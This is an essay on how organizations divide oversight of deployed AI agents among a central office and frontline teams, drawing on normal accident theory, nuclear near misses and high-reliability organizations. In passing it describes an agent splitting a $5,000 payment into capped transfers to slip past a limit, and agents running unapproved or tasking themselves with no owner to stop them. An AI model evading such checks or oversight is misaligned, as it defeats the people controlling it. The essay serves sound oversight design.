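# Centralized versus federated oversight of deployed AI agents within organizations

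## What overseeing a deployed agent involves, and who can do it

Overseeing AI agents within an organization means deciding what they may do, checking what they actually do, stopping them when they go wrong and answering for the results. Some organizations give most of this work to one central body, some leave it with the teams that use the agents, and many try to split it between the two. The question of how to divide authority over hazardous or powerful systems is much older than AI, and studies of industrial accidents, unusually safe organizations and corporate computing are all relevant to it. Companies and public bodies now face it again because they have deployed agents in customer service, software development and internal administration.

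An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through software tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no consensus on a definition. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents by a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. The agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. A system that reads a complaint, looks up the order, decides on a refund, pays it and checks that the payment arrived runs this loop, unlike a chatbot that drafts a refund letter on request.

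### How an agent differs from ordinary software

A payroll program follows steps its programmers wrote. An organization can test those steps, approve the program and expect it to do the same thing next month. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so approval given at the start covers less. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that the conditions that justified an agent's permissions when a task began may no longer hold halfway through. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives a hypothetical example in which a company caps each transaction at $1,000. An agent that has to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000, and each passes the check, so the cap doesn't stop the payment. Ordinary software could also split the payment, but only if a programmer had written it to do so.

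Agents also act faster than people can review. Reid and colleagues note that a failure can spread before anyone intervenes, and that procedures designed for a human pace of escalation become overloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise attributes the heightened risks of agents to the difficulty of intervening in time. Adding human approvers is of limited help, because people who face many requests tire of them and begin to trust the machine too readily. IMDA therefore suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Another response is to require approval for fewer actions. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lapses at the end of the session. Much of this oversight took place earlier, when Tencent decided which actions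 need a person's attention.

An organization can run many instances of one agent from a single specification, so a flaw in the specification appears in all of them. Identical agents are therefore likely to err together, whereas clerks who misunderstand a policy may misunderstand it in different ways. Agents also act at machine speed, so the business may have little slack to absorb the error, a condition the sociologist Charles Perrow called tight coupling.

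Finally, an agent can keep running after the person who started it has stopped paying attention. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) treats an agent as a standing instruction that a person gives once and the agent acts on whenever a schedule or an event triggers it. In a 2026 survey that the paper cites, 82 percent of organizations had discovered unapproved agents in operation, and only a fifth had a set procedure for taking agents out of service. These figures are rough at best because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, but practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) also feared agents that set themselves tasks indefinitely with no clear human owner to shut them down. An organization cannot rely on deterrence either, since an agent has no career or liability at stake. People with authority over the agent have to provide the restraint that those incentives provide among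 employees.

### Six decision rights

Oversight includes powers that different people can hold. A decision right is the recognized power to make a given decision about an agent. The term comes from the study of corporate computing, where *Don't Just Lead, Govern* (Weill, 2004) surveyed 256 enterprises in 23 countries. Weill separated decision rights from input rights, which entitle their holder to be heard but not to decide. His model was corporate finance, in which a chief financial officer determines who may sign checks and how the signers account for it, but does not sign every check.

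An older argument also supports not giving every right to the same people. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) observed that organizations whose decision-makers do not bear most of the risk tend to have some people initiate and implement decisions and others ratify and monitor them. Applied to agents, this would mean that one team proposes and runs an agent while another approves and checks on it. This is an analogy from the control of managers and does not settle who should oversee software, but it does show that more than one group may properly be in charge of an agent at the same time.

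Oversight of an agent comprises six decision rights:

1. Setting rules. Someone fixes which tasks agents may perform, which data they may read and which actions need a person's approval. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's guidance, sorted its internal support tickets by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Its agent handles 60 percent of tickets alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30 percent and may not touch the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.
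2. Approving deployment. This right includes more than the first launch. Release authority is the decision right to start an agent, widen its permissions or resume it after a halt.
3. Watching. The holder reads logs, receives alerts and samples the agent's work. Reid and colleagues reserve the word "oversight" for roughly this activity: keeping agents visible enough for responsible people to understand them and intervene.
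4. Stopping. Stop authority is the decision right to halt an agent without first asking a superior. An employee who can reach the off switch but expects a reprimand for using it does not have stop authority in any useful sense.
5. Investigating. After a failure, someone has to reconstruct which actions led to it and why, and needs access to the records to do so. Where several agents interact, there may be no single faulty step to find.
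6. Answering for harm. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Reid and colleagues want such a party for each agent, answerable for its actions, for the business process it carries out and for the limits placed on it.

Organizations already split these rights. PwC's Singapore branch runs three agents that draft sections of internal reports. In the allocation of responsibilities IMDA published, a use case owner confirms that the application serves a proper purpose and remains accountable for its use. A technology risk team advises on controls, an internal development group builds and monitors the system, and the employees who use the drafts review them before anyone relies on them. The allocation does not list anyone with the authority to stop the agents. This omission may matter little for a tool that produces first drafts,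 but it would be serious for an agent that sends payments.

The discussion below focuses mainly on two holders of decision rights, frontline units and central functions. A frontline unit is the team that uses or runs an agent in its daily work. A central function oversees agents across the whole organization and does not report to the units it oversees. Decision rights can also pass to vendors, individual engineers or the agents themselves. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) warns that a company may carefully document its human approvals and still leave the configuration of its agents to vendors' default settings and individual engineers' choices. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that leading AI developers disclose which go/no-go decisions in their research they refuse to delegate to agents, and how they keep staff from rubber-stamping what agents propose.

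### Three arrangements, and a retailer

Under centralized oversight, the central function holds most decision rights over agents. Under decentralized oversight, each frontline unit holds those rights for its own agents, and no common rule binds the units. Under federated oversight, the central function sets binding minimum rules and frontline units decide the rest.

Other writers use somewhat different categories. Weill called rule by senior executives a monarchy and rule by separate business units feudal. In his "federal" model, the center and the units made decisions jointly, whereas federated oversight as defined here gives each side its own decisions. Reid and colleagues use "federated" for several organizations that share a set of rules, which is a different subject. In *Strategic Focus*, the research firm Verdantix lists centralized, federated, hybrid and embedded models of AI governance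 and judges from conversations with AI leaders that the federated model is the most common.

Labels can mislead even when the definitions are clear. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. A group-wide charter on responsible AI formally applied to all of them, but in 2024 the group was still developing its means of checking compliance. The arrangement is federated on paper, but in practice a minimum rule that nobody can check binds only the units that choose to follow it.

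The running example is a hypothetical retailer with five product lines: clothing, furniture, electronics, toys and groceries. Each line runs its own customer-contact agent, which reads purchase records, decides which customers to write to, chooses an offer and sends the message. Each line's marketing team is the frontline unit for its agent. The central function is an oversight office at headquarters that reports to the chief executive and to none of the product lines. All five agents run on the same vendor's language model, and company policy allows each customer one marketing contact a day. The example builds on one from Forrester, in which five agents each keep to the daily limit but one customer still receives five messages.

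| Decision right | Centralized | Decentralized | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Office | Each team | Office sets the binding minimum; each team adds its own rules |
| Approving deployment | Office | Each team | Each team, if its agent meets the minimum |
| Watching | Office | Each team | Each team, with whatever reports to the office the minimum requires |
| Stopping | Office | Each team | Each team; also the office, if the minimum gives it that power |
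| Investigating | Office | Each team | Each team, except for cases the minimum assigns to the office |
| Answering for harm | Office | Each team | Each team for its agent; office for the minimum rules |

The table shows pure forms, and few real organizations will match one column in every row. The retailer could let its office set every rule and approve every agent while allowing any team to halt its own agent at once. That would still count as centralized, since the office would hold most of the rights, but it would work very differently from the pure form in an emergency. The federated column depends heavily on what the minimum rules contain. Teams have wide discretion if the rules fill two pages, but the arrangement is effectively centralized if they fill two hundred. The last row covers only responsibility inside the company. The retailer as a whole remains accountable to customers and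 regulators for what its agents do.

### Authority among people and control among agents

Engineers also use "centralized" to describe software in which one agent directs others, which is easy to confuse with centralized oversight. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes a single orchestrator with "global decision authority" over the collaboration. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) borrow from the theory of human organizations and call a system centralized when a small group of agents governs it.

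*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations of agents on six sets of test tasks. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and the system merely combined their outputs, and by a factor of 4.4 when an orchestrator checked the work first. The study measured how language models pass work to one another. No office, team or manager took part, so it cannot show that a company should give its central function more power. The benefit of an orchestrator also varied with the task. Centralized coordination improved performance on structured financial reasoning by 80.8 percent over a single agent, but every design with several agents did worse than a single agent at planning.

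The retailer could combine the two kinds of centralization in any way. One orchestrator could schedule messages for all five product lines while each team kept the right to halt its own agent. Or the office could hold every decision right over the five agents without any software linking them. The retailer would still need human oversight with an orchestrator, which would be a sixth agent serving all five lines. It would have to decide which team, if any, counts as the orchestrator's frontline unit. Most companies can leave that question aside for now, because in their 2026 consultations with industry, Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organization deliberately connect different agents across several business functions.

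### Where the positions part

Supporters of central authority and supporters of frontline authority disagree about who should hold the six rights largely because they disagree on four questions of fact and judgment.

One is knowledge. The clothing team knows its customers and sees its agent's messages every day, but it may not understand how the agent works or recognize early signs of failure. Do frontline units know enough to oversee agents, or does oversight require specialists that only a central function can bring together?

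Who should oversee an agent also depends on whether its failures stay inside the unit that caused them. If an agent's mistakes harm only the product line that runs it, there is a good case for letting that line manage the risk.

Centralized and federated oversight also differ in who can stop a running agent and how quickly. A team can act on what it sees without waiting for headquarters, but its sales targets give it a reason to delay. An independent office has no such targets, but it may learn of the problem late.

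It may also be unclear who is accountable when five teams, an oversight office and a vendor have each made some of the decisions behind a harmful message.

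## Perrow's argument that some systems need both central and local authority

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued with additions in 1999) argues that some hazardous technologies need firm central direction and free local judgment at the same time, and that organizations have found no way to provide both. Other researchers call this normal accident theory. Perrow drew on nuclear plants, chemical works and ships, but his argument also bears on whether a central function or frontline units should oversee AI agents. If he is right, some deployments will be unsafe under either, and reassigning decision rights will not help unless the organization also changes the deployment.

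### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Two water circuits cooled the reactor. The primary circuit, which was under high pressure, carried heat from the core to the secondary circuit, where it made steam for the turbines. The accident began when the secondary circuit's pumps stopped. Piccard (2011), in a review of *Normal Accidents*, gives the probable cause as a leak of perhaps a cup of water, which set off a false control signal.

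Emergency pumps started, but valves left shut after maintenance two days earlier blocked the water. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have alerted the operators. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a core keeps producing heat long after the chain reaction stops. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened. Thirteen seconds into this sequence, the valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed. The light registered only that the control system had sent the command to close.

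Coolant ran out through the valve for 140 minutes. The operators did not know this, and their readings suggested that the primary circuit held too much water. They had learned in training to keep a particular tank from overfilling, so they cut back the emergency water that the core needed. More than half of the core melted. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

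Perrow points out that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the fourth involved a newly installed safety device. The operators could have dealt easily with any one of them alone. He did not think that the company had tried very hard to prevent accidents. What alarmed him more was the possibility that trying hard would not have been enough, for reasons that he set out roughly as follows:

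1. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment.
2. People therefore add backups and alarms, which usually cope with failures that come one at a time.
3. In some systems, small failures can combine in ways that no designer foresaw and that no operator understands until it is too late.
4. In some of these systems, the trouble also spreads faster than people can diagnose it.
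5. A system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well people run it.

"Normal" in the book's title means inevitable, as in Perrow's remark that "it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He allows that normal accidents may be very rare.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow uses "interactive complexity" for the tendency of a system's parts to affect one another in ways that are unfamiliar, or unplanned and unexpected, and that people either cannot see or cannot immediately understand (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). He calls the opposite kind of interaction linear. On an assembly line, for example, a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is more complex,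 because one failed heat exchanger disturbs both processes and operators face two sets of symptoms at once.

A large or advanced system is not necessarily complex in this sense. Perrow considers the production of fighter planes linear and a university complex. The difference is one of degree, since linear interactions predominate in every system. In Piccard's illustration, a system in which 90 percent of interactions are linear, instead of 99 percent, would be much more prone to the kind of accident Perrow describes.

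A system is tightly coupled when it has so little slack that a change in one part quickly affects others. In Perrow's account, the process in such a system cannot wait, its steps have a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there are few spare supplies or people. Its designers have to build in buffers beforehand because operators will have little chance to improvise them. A university is loosely coupled because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and can delay or retract a bad decision.

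### The authority dilemma

Perrow's advice on authority follows from these two properties. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF summarizes his advice for each combination of the two in *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*. The examples in the table are Perrow's.

| Interactions | Coupling | Examples | Authority that the system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Loose | Most manufacturing, the post office | Central or local; either works |
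| Linear | Tight | Dams, rail transport | Central |
| Complex | Loose | Universities, research firms | Local |
| Complex | Tight | Nuclear plants, chemical plants | Central and local at once |

Complex systems need local discretion because headquarters cannot write a procedure for a combination of failures that nobody has imagined. Perrow thinks that only the operators close to the process can make sense of such a combination. Tightly coupled systems also need central direction, because units do not have time to work out their own responses and two sensible local responses may clash. In Perrow's view, only the top of the organization can see the state of the whole system, so it has to plan the emergency response beforehand, drill it and expect prompt obedience.

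A plant that is both complex and tightly coupled needs operators who obey orders immediately but also disregard them when their own diagnosis differs. Perrow tried to reconcile the two and reported that "we could not find a way to have both." In a later encyclopedia article, he slightly more cautiously called the combination "difficult, and perhaps impossible." He also found that risky systems tended to err toward centralization, which he attributed to the preferences of designers and managers.

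Three Mile Island supports only part of Perrow's argument. The operators followed their training and made the accident worse, which counts against relying on central procedures. But giving them more discretion would have helped only if someone in the control room had understood the readings. Nobody did for two hours, until someone who had just arrived worked out what they meant.

An organization can reduce some of the conflict between central and local authority by having a central office write the rules while each team keeps the authority to stop its own agent. But this doesn't resolve the conflict that worried Perrow most, which arises when both sides have a claim to the same decision in the same few minutes. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers dispute Perrow's claim that the two kinds of authority are incompatible, arguing that carrier crews combine them.

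### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on the United States' nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The test was demanding because the armed forces had discipline, money and strong reasons to prevent accidents, and no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident. Sagan still found a long series of close calls.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an intruder that turned out to be a bear prompted a sabotage alarm at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota. In Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, Sagan recounts that a wiring mistake at Volk Field, a base in Wisconsin, set off the klaxon for a Soviet attack instead of the sabotage alarm, and pilots started their engines. A commander telephoned Duluth to check, then drove onto the runway with lights flashing to stop them.

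The faulty wiring at Volk Field did no harm until an alarm at another base exposed it. The local commander then acted on his own initiative to prevent a launch, but he needed information from Duluth and enough time to make a call. With only ten seconds, an equally alert commander could not have prevented it.

Perrow describes a later false alarm that came from a safety check. Equipment at the US air defense headquarters continuously sent a message to test its lines to the command posts. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. When a 46-cent chip failed, the zero became a two, and bomber crews started their engines. Headquarters had no monitor showing what its equipment sent. The operators at Three Mile Island had the same problem with the relief valve. A company would have it with an agent if it logged the agent's instructions but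 never checked what the agent did.

Sagan also added two causes of accidents to Perrow's account. People in organizations have limited attention and knowledge, so they make poor decisions under uncertainty. Groups within an organization protect their own interests, which in the nuclear forces weakened training and kept people from learning from accidents. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the problems "were not the product of incompetent organizations" and reflected inherent limits on what organizations can do.

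Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), however, remark in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Sagan's cases could be read as evidence of either luck or a robust system, since every near miss is also an accident that something prevented. The Volk Field episode fits both readings, but it does show that one unit can have a hidden fault that matters only when another unit acts. This is a problem for any arrangement in which each unit checks only itself.

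### When a second safeguard makes things worse

The usual remedy for unreliable parts is redundancy, meaning a backup that takes over or a second person who checks. Sagan came to think that redundancy can backfire. In 1968 a US bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its mission was to watch the base's early-warning radar and give commanders a second source of information about an attack. But the flight also brought nuclear weapons to a place where a crash might have looked like an attack. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States ended its airborne alert flights the day after the crash.

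Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied the argument to guards at nuclear sites and distinguished three ways in which adding guards could reduce security. The first is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts or safeguards at once. The second is social shirking, in which people take less care because they expect somebody else to catch the problem. The third is overcompensation, in which people take larger risks because they feel better protected. The Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986, illustrates two of these. Its joints had a primary and a backup seal. Leveson and colleagues note that the primary seal's failure led the backup to fail, and that confidence in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

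Later work supports the argument in part. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an effect follows from given assumptions, but not how often it occurs at real sites. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's reasoning shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

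The same caution applies to agents. If the retailer's oversight office and the clothing team both review the clothing agent's messages, each may read less closely because the other is reading too. Together they could catch fewer errors than one reviewer who knows that nobody else will look. A second agent that checks the first would not become less thorough for this reason, but if both run on the same vendor's model, they may miss the same errors. Neither risk is a reason to have only one reviewer. The retailer could give each reviewer a different task and occasionally plant an error to see who finds it.

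### Perrow's remedies

Perrow's best-known recommendation was to abandon the technologies with the most catastrophic potential, including nuclear power and nuclear weapons. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) proposed less drastic changes, including splitting a complex and tightly coupled system into units joined by monitored links. Each unit can then run by local judgment, while someone watches the limited number of links through which trouble could spread between units. He accepted that this would be less efficient. Air traffic control works somewhat like this. Leveson and colleagues describe how it divides the sky into sectors, controls each handover between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

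Perrow also wanted designers to prefer crude, robust designs to elegant, sensitive ones, and to include safety measures from the start. He argued that safeguards added later cause a disproportionate share of accidents. The standard example is the Fermi reactor in Michigan. Its builders installed a piece of zirconium sheet metal because a safety committee insisted on it, and the part was not on the blueprints. In 1966 it tore loose and blocked the coolant, which melted some of the fuel. An organization that adds an approval step or filter to a running agent should therefore test it like any other change to the system.

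Perrow also recommended changing the organization itself by giving some people the explicit job of being skeptical, rewarding staff who report errors and, most important in his view, giving outsiders a larger part in accident investigations. His book describes a US aviation reporting system that received more than 4,000 reports a year. Pilots and controllers had not supported an earlier program sponsored by the aviation regulator, but they shared what they knew with the later system, which had no power to punish them. NASA hired an independent contractor for it, and it promised immunity except in extreme cases.

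### Objections to the theory

*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) concludes that nothing could disprove the theory. A long period without an accident does not rule out one next year. Whether an event counts as a normal accident also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Suppose the retailer's clothing agent sends a wrong discount and the other agents react to the resulting sales. An analyst who studies only the clothing agent would see a simple component failure, while one who studies all five agents would see an unexpected interaction. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory, because designers continue to build as though it were false.

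This objection defeats "inevitable" as a scientific prediction, but it does less damage to the comparative claim that complex and tightly coupled systems have more accidents of this kind than others with similar hazards. Researchers could test that claim if they could measure complexity and coupling without first looking at the accident record. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred that a system was loosely coupled because he knew it had few accidents. He later welcomed Wolf and Berniker's study of chemical plants as an effective measurement that supported the theory. One favorable study in one industry provides some support, but hardly enough to justify a score for "coupling" on a company's risk form.

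Leveson and colleagues extend the criticism of measurement by noting that Perrow assigned whole industries to one combination of complexity and coupling, although plants within an industry differ. They also argue that the industries he considered most dangerous do not have the worst records, citing accidents in mining, refineries and chemical plants. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because Perrow himself classed chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled, and he attributed most mining accidents to ordinary component failures, which his theory does not set out to explain.

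The properties can also change during an emergency. SINTEF examined a gas blowout on Norway's Snorre A oil platform during a well operation that its planners had not considered especially complex. Once gas was escaping, the crew needed fresh drilling mud to control the well, but a supply ship might have ignited the gas. They also needed the main power supply to pump mud, but had shut it down for the same reason. The psychologist Karl Weick observed something similar in the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife, when crowding and poor visibility had left the airport with much less slack than usual. An agent classified as simple when it was approved may no longer be simple when the organization is unusually busy.

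Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, raises a different objection, that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents. He also argues that adding group interests, as Sagan did, replaces the theory instead of extending it. Perrow's own estimates for US nuclear plants, as reported by Piccard, support the first objection. Of about 3,000 reported events a year, a tenth were accidents, and perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those accidents involved unforeseen interactions. That comes to 15 to 30 events a year, or at most 1 percent of the reports. Perrow also conceded that Chernobyl, Challenger and the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984 resulted from large and avoidable mistakes. Most agent failures are likely to be avoidable too, and an organization that has not yet listed its agents has more urgent problems than the authority dilemma.

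The objection that matters most in practice comes from Dulac and colleagues, who accept that redundancy adds complexity but say that Perrow considered no other engineering solution. Engineers can remove a hazard, simplify a design, loosen its coupling or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong ones. They can also limit the damage without knowing its cause, as lifeboats do. Withholding a tool from an AI agent is a way of removing a hazard. For example, an agent that cannot issue refunds will not issue a wrong one. The criticism is unfair to Perrow's 1999 article, which recommends splitting systems up, but it does undermine his pessimism, because if people can loosen the coupling, the dilemma results partly from how they built the system.

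### The retailer under two designs

Suppose the retailer's five agents all read the same purchase records, and the clothing agent misreads a price file and offers customers $40 off instead of $4. Clothing sales jump. The other four agents see the jump, treat these customers as eager buyers and send them offers too. Each of the four does what its team wanted. The furniture team notices an odd rise in discounts but finds nothing wrong with its own agent. These interactions are complex in Perrow's sense because nobody planned the path between the agents and no single team can see all of it.

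In the first design, each agent sends its messages as soon as it has written them, with no limit on the value of its offers. If the clothing agent sends 10,000 messages in an hour and 5 percent of the recipients use the offer, the retailer loses $20,000 in that hour, before counting the other four agents. The agents are complex and tightly coupled, so the retailer faces Perrow's dilemma. The clothing team is best placed to trace the fault to the price file, but only someone with authority over all five agents can stop it from spreading, and that person may have to act before the team finds the cause.

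The second design holds every message for two hours and limits each agent to $40,000 in offers a day. That covers 10,000 ordinary offers or 1,000 of the mistaken ones, and a person has to approve any more. At the same rate of use, the mistake costs $2,000 that day. Unlike the cap on single transactions in Forrester's example, a daily limit still works if an agent splits one large offer into several small ones. The agents still affect one another through the purchase records, so their interactions remain complex, but the agents are now loosely coupled. Perrow's scheme would leave them to local judgment. The retailer could also make the interactions more linear by letting each agent read only its own line's purchases.

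Loosening the coupling has drawbacks. The two-hour delay stops the clothing team from promptly reminding customers who have just abandoned a purchase, and the team may reasonably want those sales. The delay also protects against mistakes only if someone checks the waiting messages, which is least likely during the Christmas rush, when a mistake would reach the most customers.

The teams also cannot achieve the second design by each deciding for itself. If four lines accept the delay and electronics refuses, the electronics agent can still react within seconds to whatever appears in the shared records. The oversight office has to impose the delay and the spending limit on all five lines in advance. It then has less need to take command during an emergency, because each team has two hours to use what it knows.

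## The case for frontline authority: high-reliability organizations

Perrow could not find a way to combine firm central direction with free local judgment. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought some organizations already combined the two. Beginning in the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied hazardous operations that had far fewer accidents than theory had led them to expect. They used the term "high-reliability organizations" for those said to run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. They reported that junior staff in these organizations could make important decisions, including the decision to stop work, without weakening the chain of command. If that is right and carries over to AI agents, a company could give its frontline units real authority over agents and still keep central control.

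### What the Berkeley group studied

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, name three subjects: Pacific Gas and Electric's electricity grid in California, the US air traffic control system, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The group later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, stresses that the researchers chose organizations they already believed to be unusually reliable. They did not set out to test a large sample.

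The carriers became the best-known case. Crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and live weapons. Many sailors are about 20 years old. Half of the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months. For three years, a team of three senior researchers followed two carriers, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned how the tower launched and recovered aircraft. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were little use because the team did not yet know enough about the work to design them.

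The researchers concluded that probably nobody in the Navy knew every task on a carrier and how all the tasks fitted together. The written manuals listed past errors to avoid but gave little guidance on making the whole operation run well. Long-serving petty officers carried that knowledge from ship to ship, and crews trained continuously. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment.

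### Authority that moves with the pace of work

In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini distinguished three modes of authority. The same people move between them, sometimes several times a day. The last column applies the modes to the retailer with five customer-contact agents.

| Mode | Who decides | At sea or in air traffic control | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
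| Routine | Superiors, by rank and standard procedure | Officers give orders down the chain of command | Managers approve each campaign under the company's rules |
| High tempo | Whoever has the skill and current information | Colleagues gather behind a busy controller to watch for trouble and offer advice | During a sale, the analyst watching the agent decides whether to narrow its offers |
| Emergency | People with duties that they have rehearsed | The crew carries out a practiced drill | One person cuts off the agent's access and another warns the other four teams |

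A carrier keeps its steep hierarchy of ranks throughout. Rochlin and colleagues found that the hierarchy even helped the informal arrangements work, because everyone knew their position and officers gained more from a good joint result than from undermining one another. Officers from different units planned the next day's flights by arguing and bargaining, and a superior gave a direct order only if they deadlocked, which was rare. Roberts, Stout and Halpern (1994), in *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, likewise found that decision processes on two nuclear-powered carriers changed often, and that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions.

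The group's accounts of emergencies do not quite agree. La Porte and Consolini describe rehearsed duties, whereas Roberts writes that decisions move to the people with expertise. Both can be true if crews follow drills for the emergencies planners foresaw and turn to experts for the rest. But Perrow worried about emergencies that nobody had foreseen and that left no time to find the expert.

### The right to stop flight operations

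Events on a flight deck can happen too quickly for anyone to consult a superior. Rochlin and colleagues report that even the lowest-ranked sailor on the deck therefore had the authority, and under the proper circumstances the duty, to suspend flight operations immediately. Superiors might later review or criticize the decision, but they would not punish a mistaken halt, and they often publicly congratulated a sailor who turned out to be right.

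The obligation to stop flights is as important as the permission, because it removes a sailor's excuse for staying silent when the danger is uncertain and stopping might be embarrassing. Junior sailors could halt flights but not restart them on their own judgment. The arrangement also did not cover the navigation bridge, which worked under more formal rules, though Roberts thought the bridge would have benefited from one like it.

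Catching a mistake rarely depended on one sailor, because many people followed each important decision. A landing jet catches one of four cables stretched across the deck. Each cable runs to its own engine, which slows the jet, and operators must set all four engines for the incoming aircraft's speed and weight. As many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening as the crew called out the settings. Experienced listeners knew the routine so well that they reacted almost instantly to any departure from it, even without following every word.

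In April 1987 the carrier Enterprise recorded its 250,000th landing. Those landings had required about a million engine settings, and no recorded setting error had cost the ship an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years. The Navy did not record wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so these figures show how well crews caught errors rather than how often they made them.

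This redundancy is better than the forms Sagan criticized. The four engines were in separate compartments with separate operators, so all four could be wrong together only if the mistake came from the tower, which had further checks of its own. The listeners' own work also depended on a safe landing, so they had a reason not to leave the checking to others. Copying five managers on an agent's alerts doesn't give a company this kind of redundancy.

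### Weick's answer to Perrow

Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley researchers soon after they began, offered a general explanation in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987). He argued that an organization can centralize the premises of decisions and leave the decisions to people on the spot. Perrow, by contrast, had treated central and local authority as alternatives for making the same decision.

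The center first selects, trains and socializes people until they share assumptions about what counts as danger, which goal gives way when two conflict, and what their colleagues will do. Because they share these assumptions, they can act separately without waiting for orders, and their decisions will still tend to fit together. Training includes stories and simulations because an organization that cannot tolerate serious accidents cannot rely on such accidents to learn. Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick later applied a similar idea to hospitals in *Doing No Harm*, describing safety culture as partly a matter of identifying the premises that bear on safety and directing attention to them.

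At the retailer, the oversight office might teach all five teams to hold a message whenever they are unsure that the customer agreed to receive it. The clothing and grocery teams could then face different problems that no rule covers, and both would hold the message. "Put the customer first" would not work as well, because one team could take it as a reason to send a generous discount and another as a reason to leave the customer alone.

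On Weick's argument, central and local authority can coexist if the center instills shared premises in advance. But a company may not be able to instill them as thoroughly as the Navy, which houses its recruits on a ship and trains them continually. Shared premises can also be wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island had all learned to fear an overfilled tank, so none of them was well placed to correct the others. A false premise that the center has taught to everyone is a common-cause failure, and it is harder to find than a broken part because nobody disputes it.

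### The five principles

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the research into five principles, which consultants and hospital managers have since made much better known than the original studies:

1. Preoccupation with failure. People study small errors and near misses, and treat a long quiet period as a reason to look harder.
2. Reluctance to simplify. They bring in people with different backgrounds and keep more than one explanation open.
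3. Sensitivity to operations. Someone always has a detailed picture of what is happening now.
4. Commitment to resilience. Teams practice improvising, because some surprises will get past every precaution.
5. Deference to expertise. A decision moves to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

The fifth principle bears most directly on who should oversee agents. In Roberts's account, it applies in emergencies and high-tempo operations, while routine decisions stay with the hierarchy. Managers concentrate on the larger picture and let people close to the work make operational decisions. They still monitor those decisions, intervene when they see something about to go wrong, and can take back the authority they delegated.

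For this to work, people must know who knows what. Carrier crews learned this by rotating through jobs, training one another and becoming familiar with several tasks besides their own. They also had to recognize when a problem exceeded their knowledge and pass it on. When two people claim to be the expert, someone still has to choose between them and may not have time to choose well.

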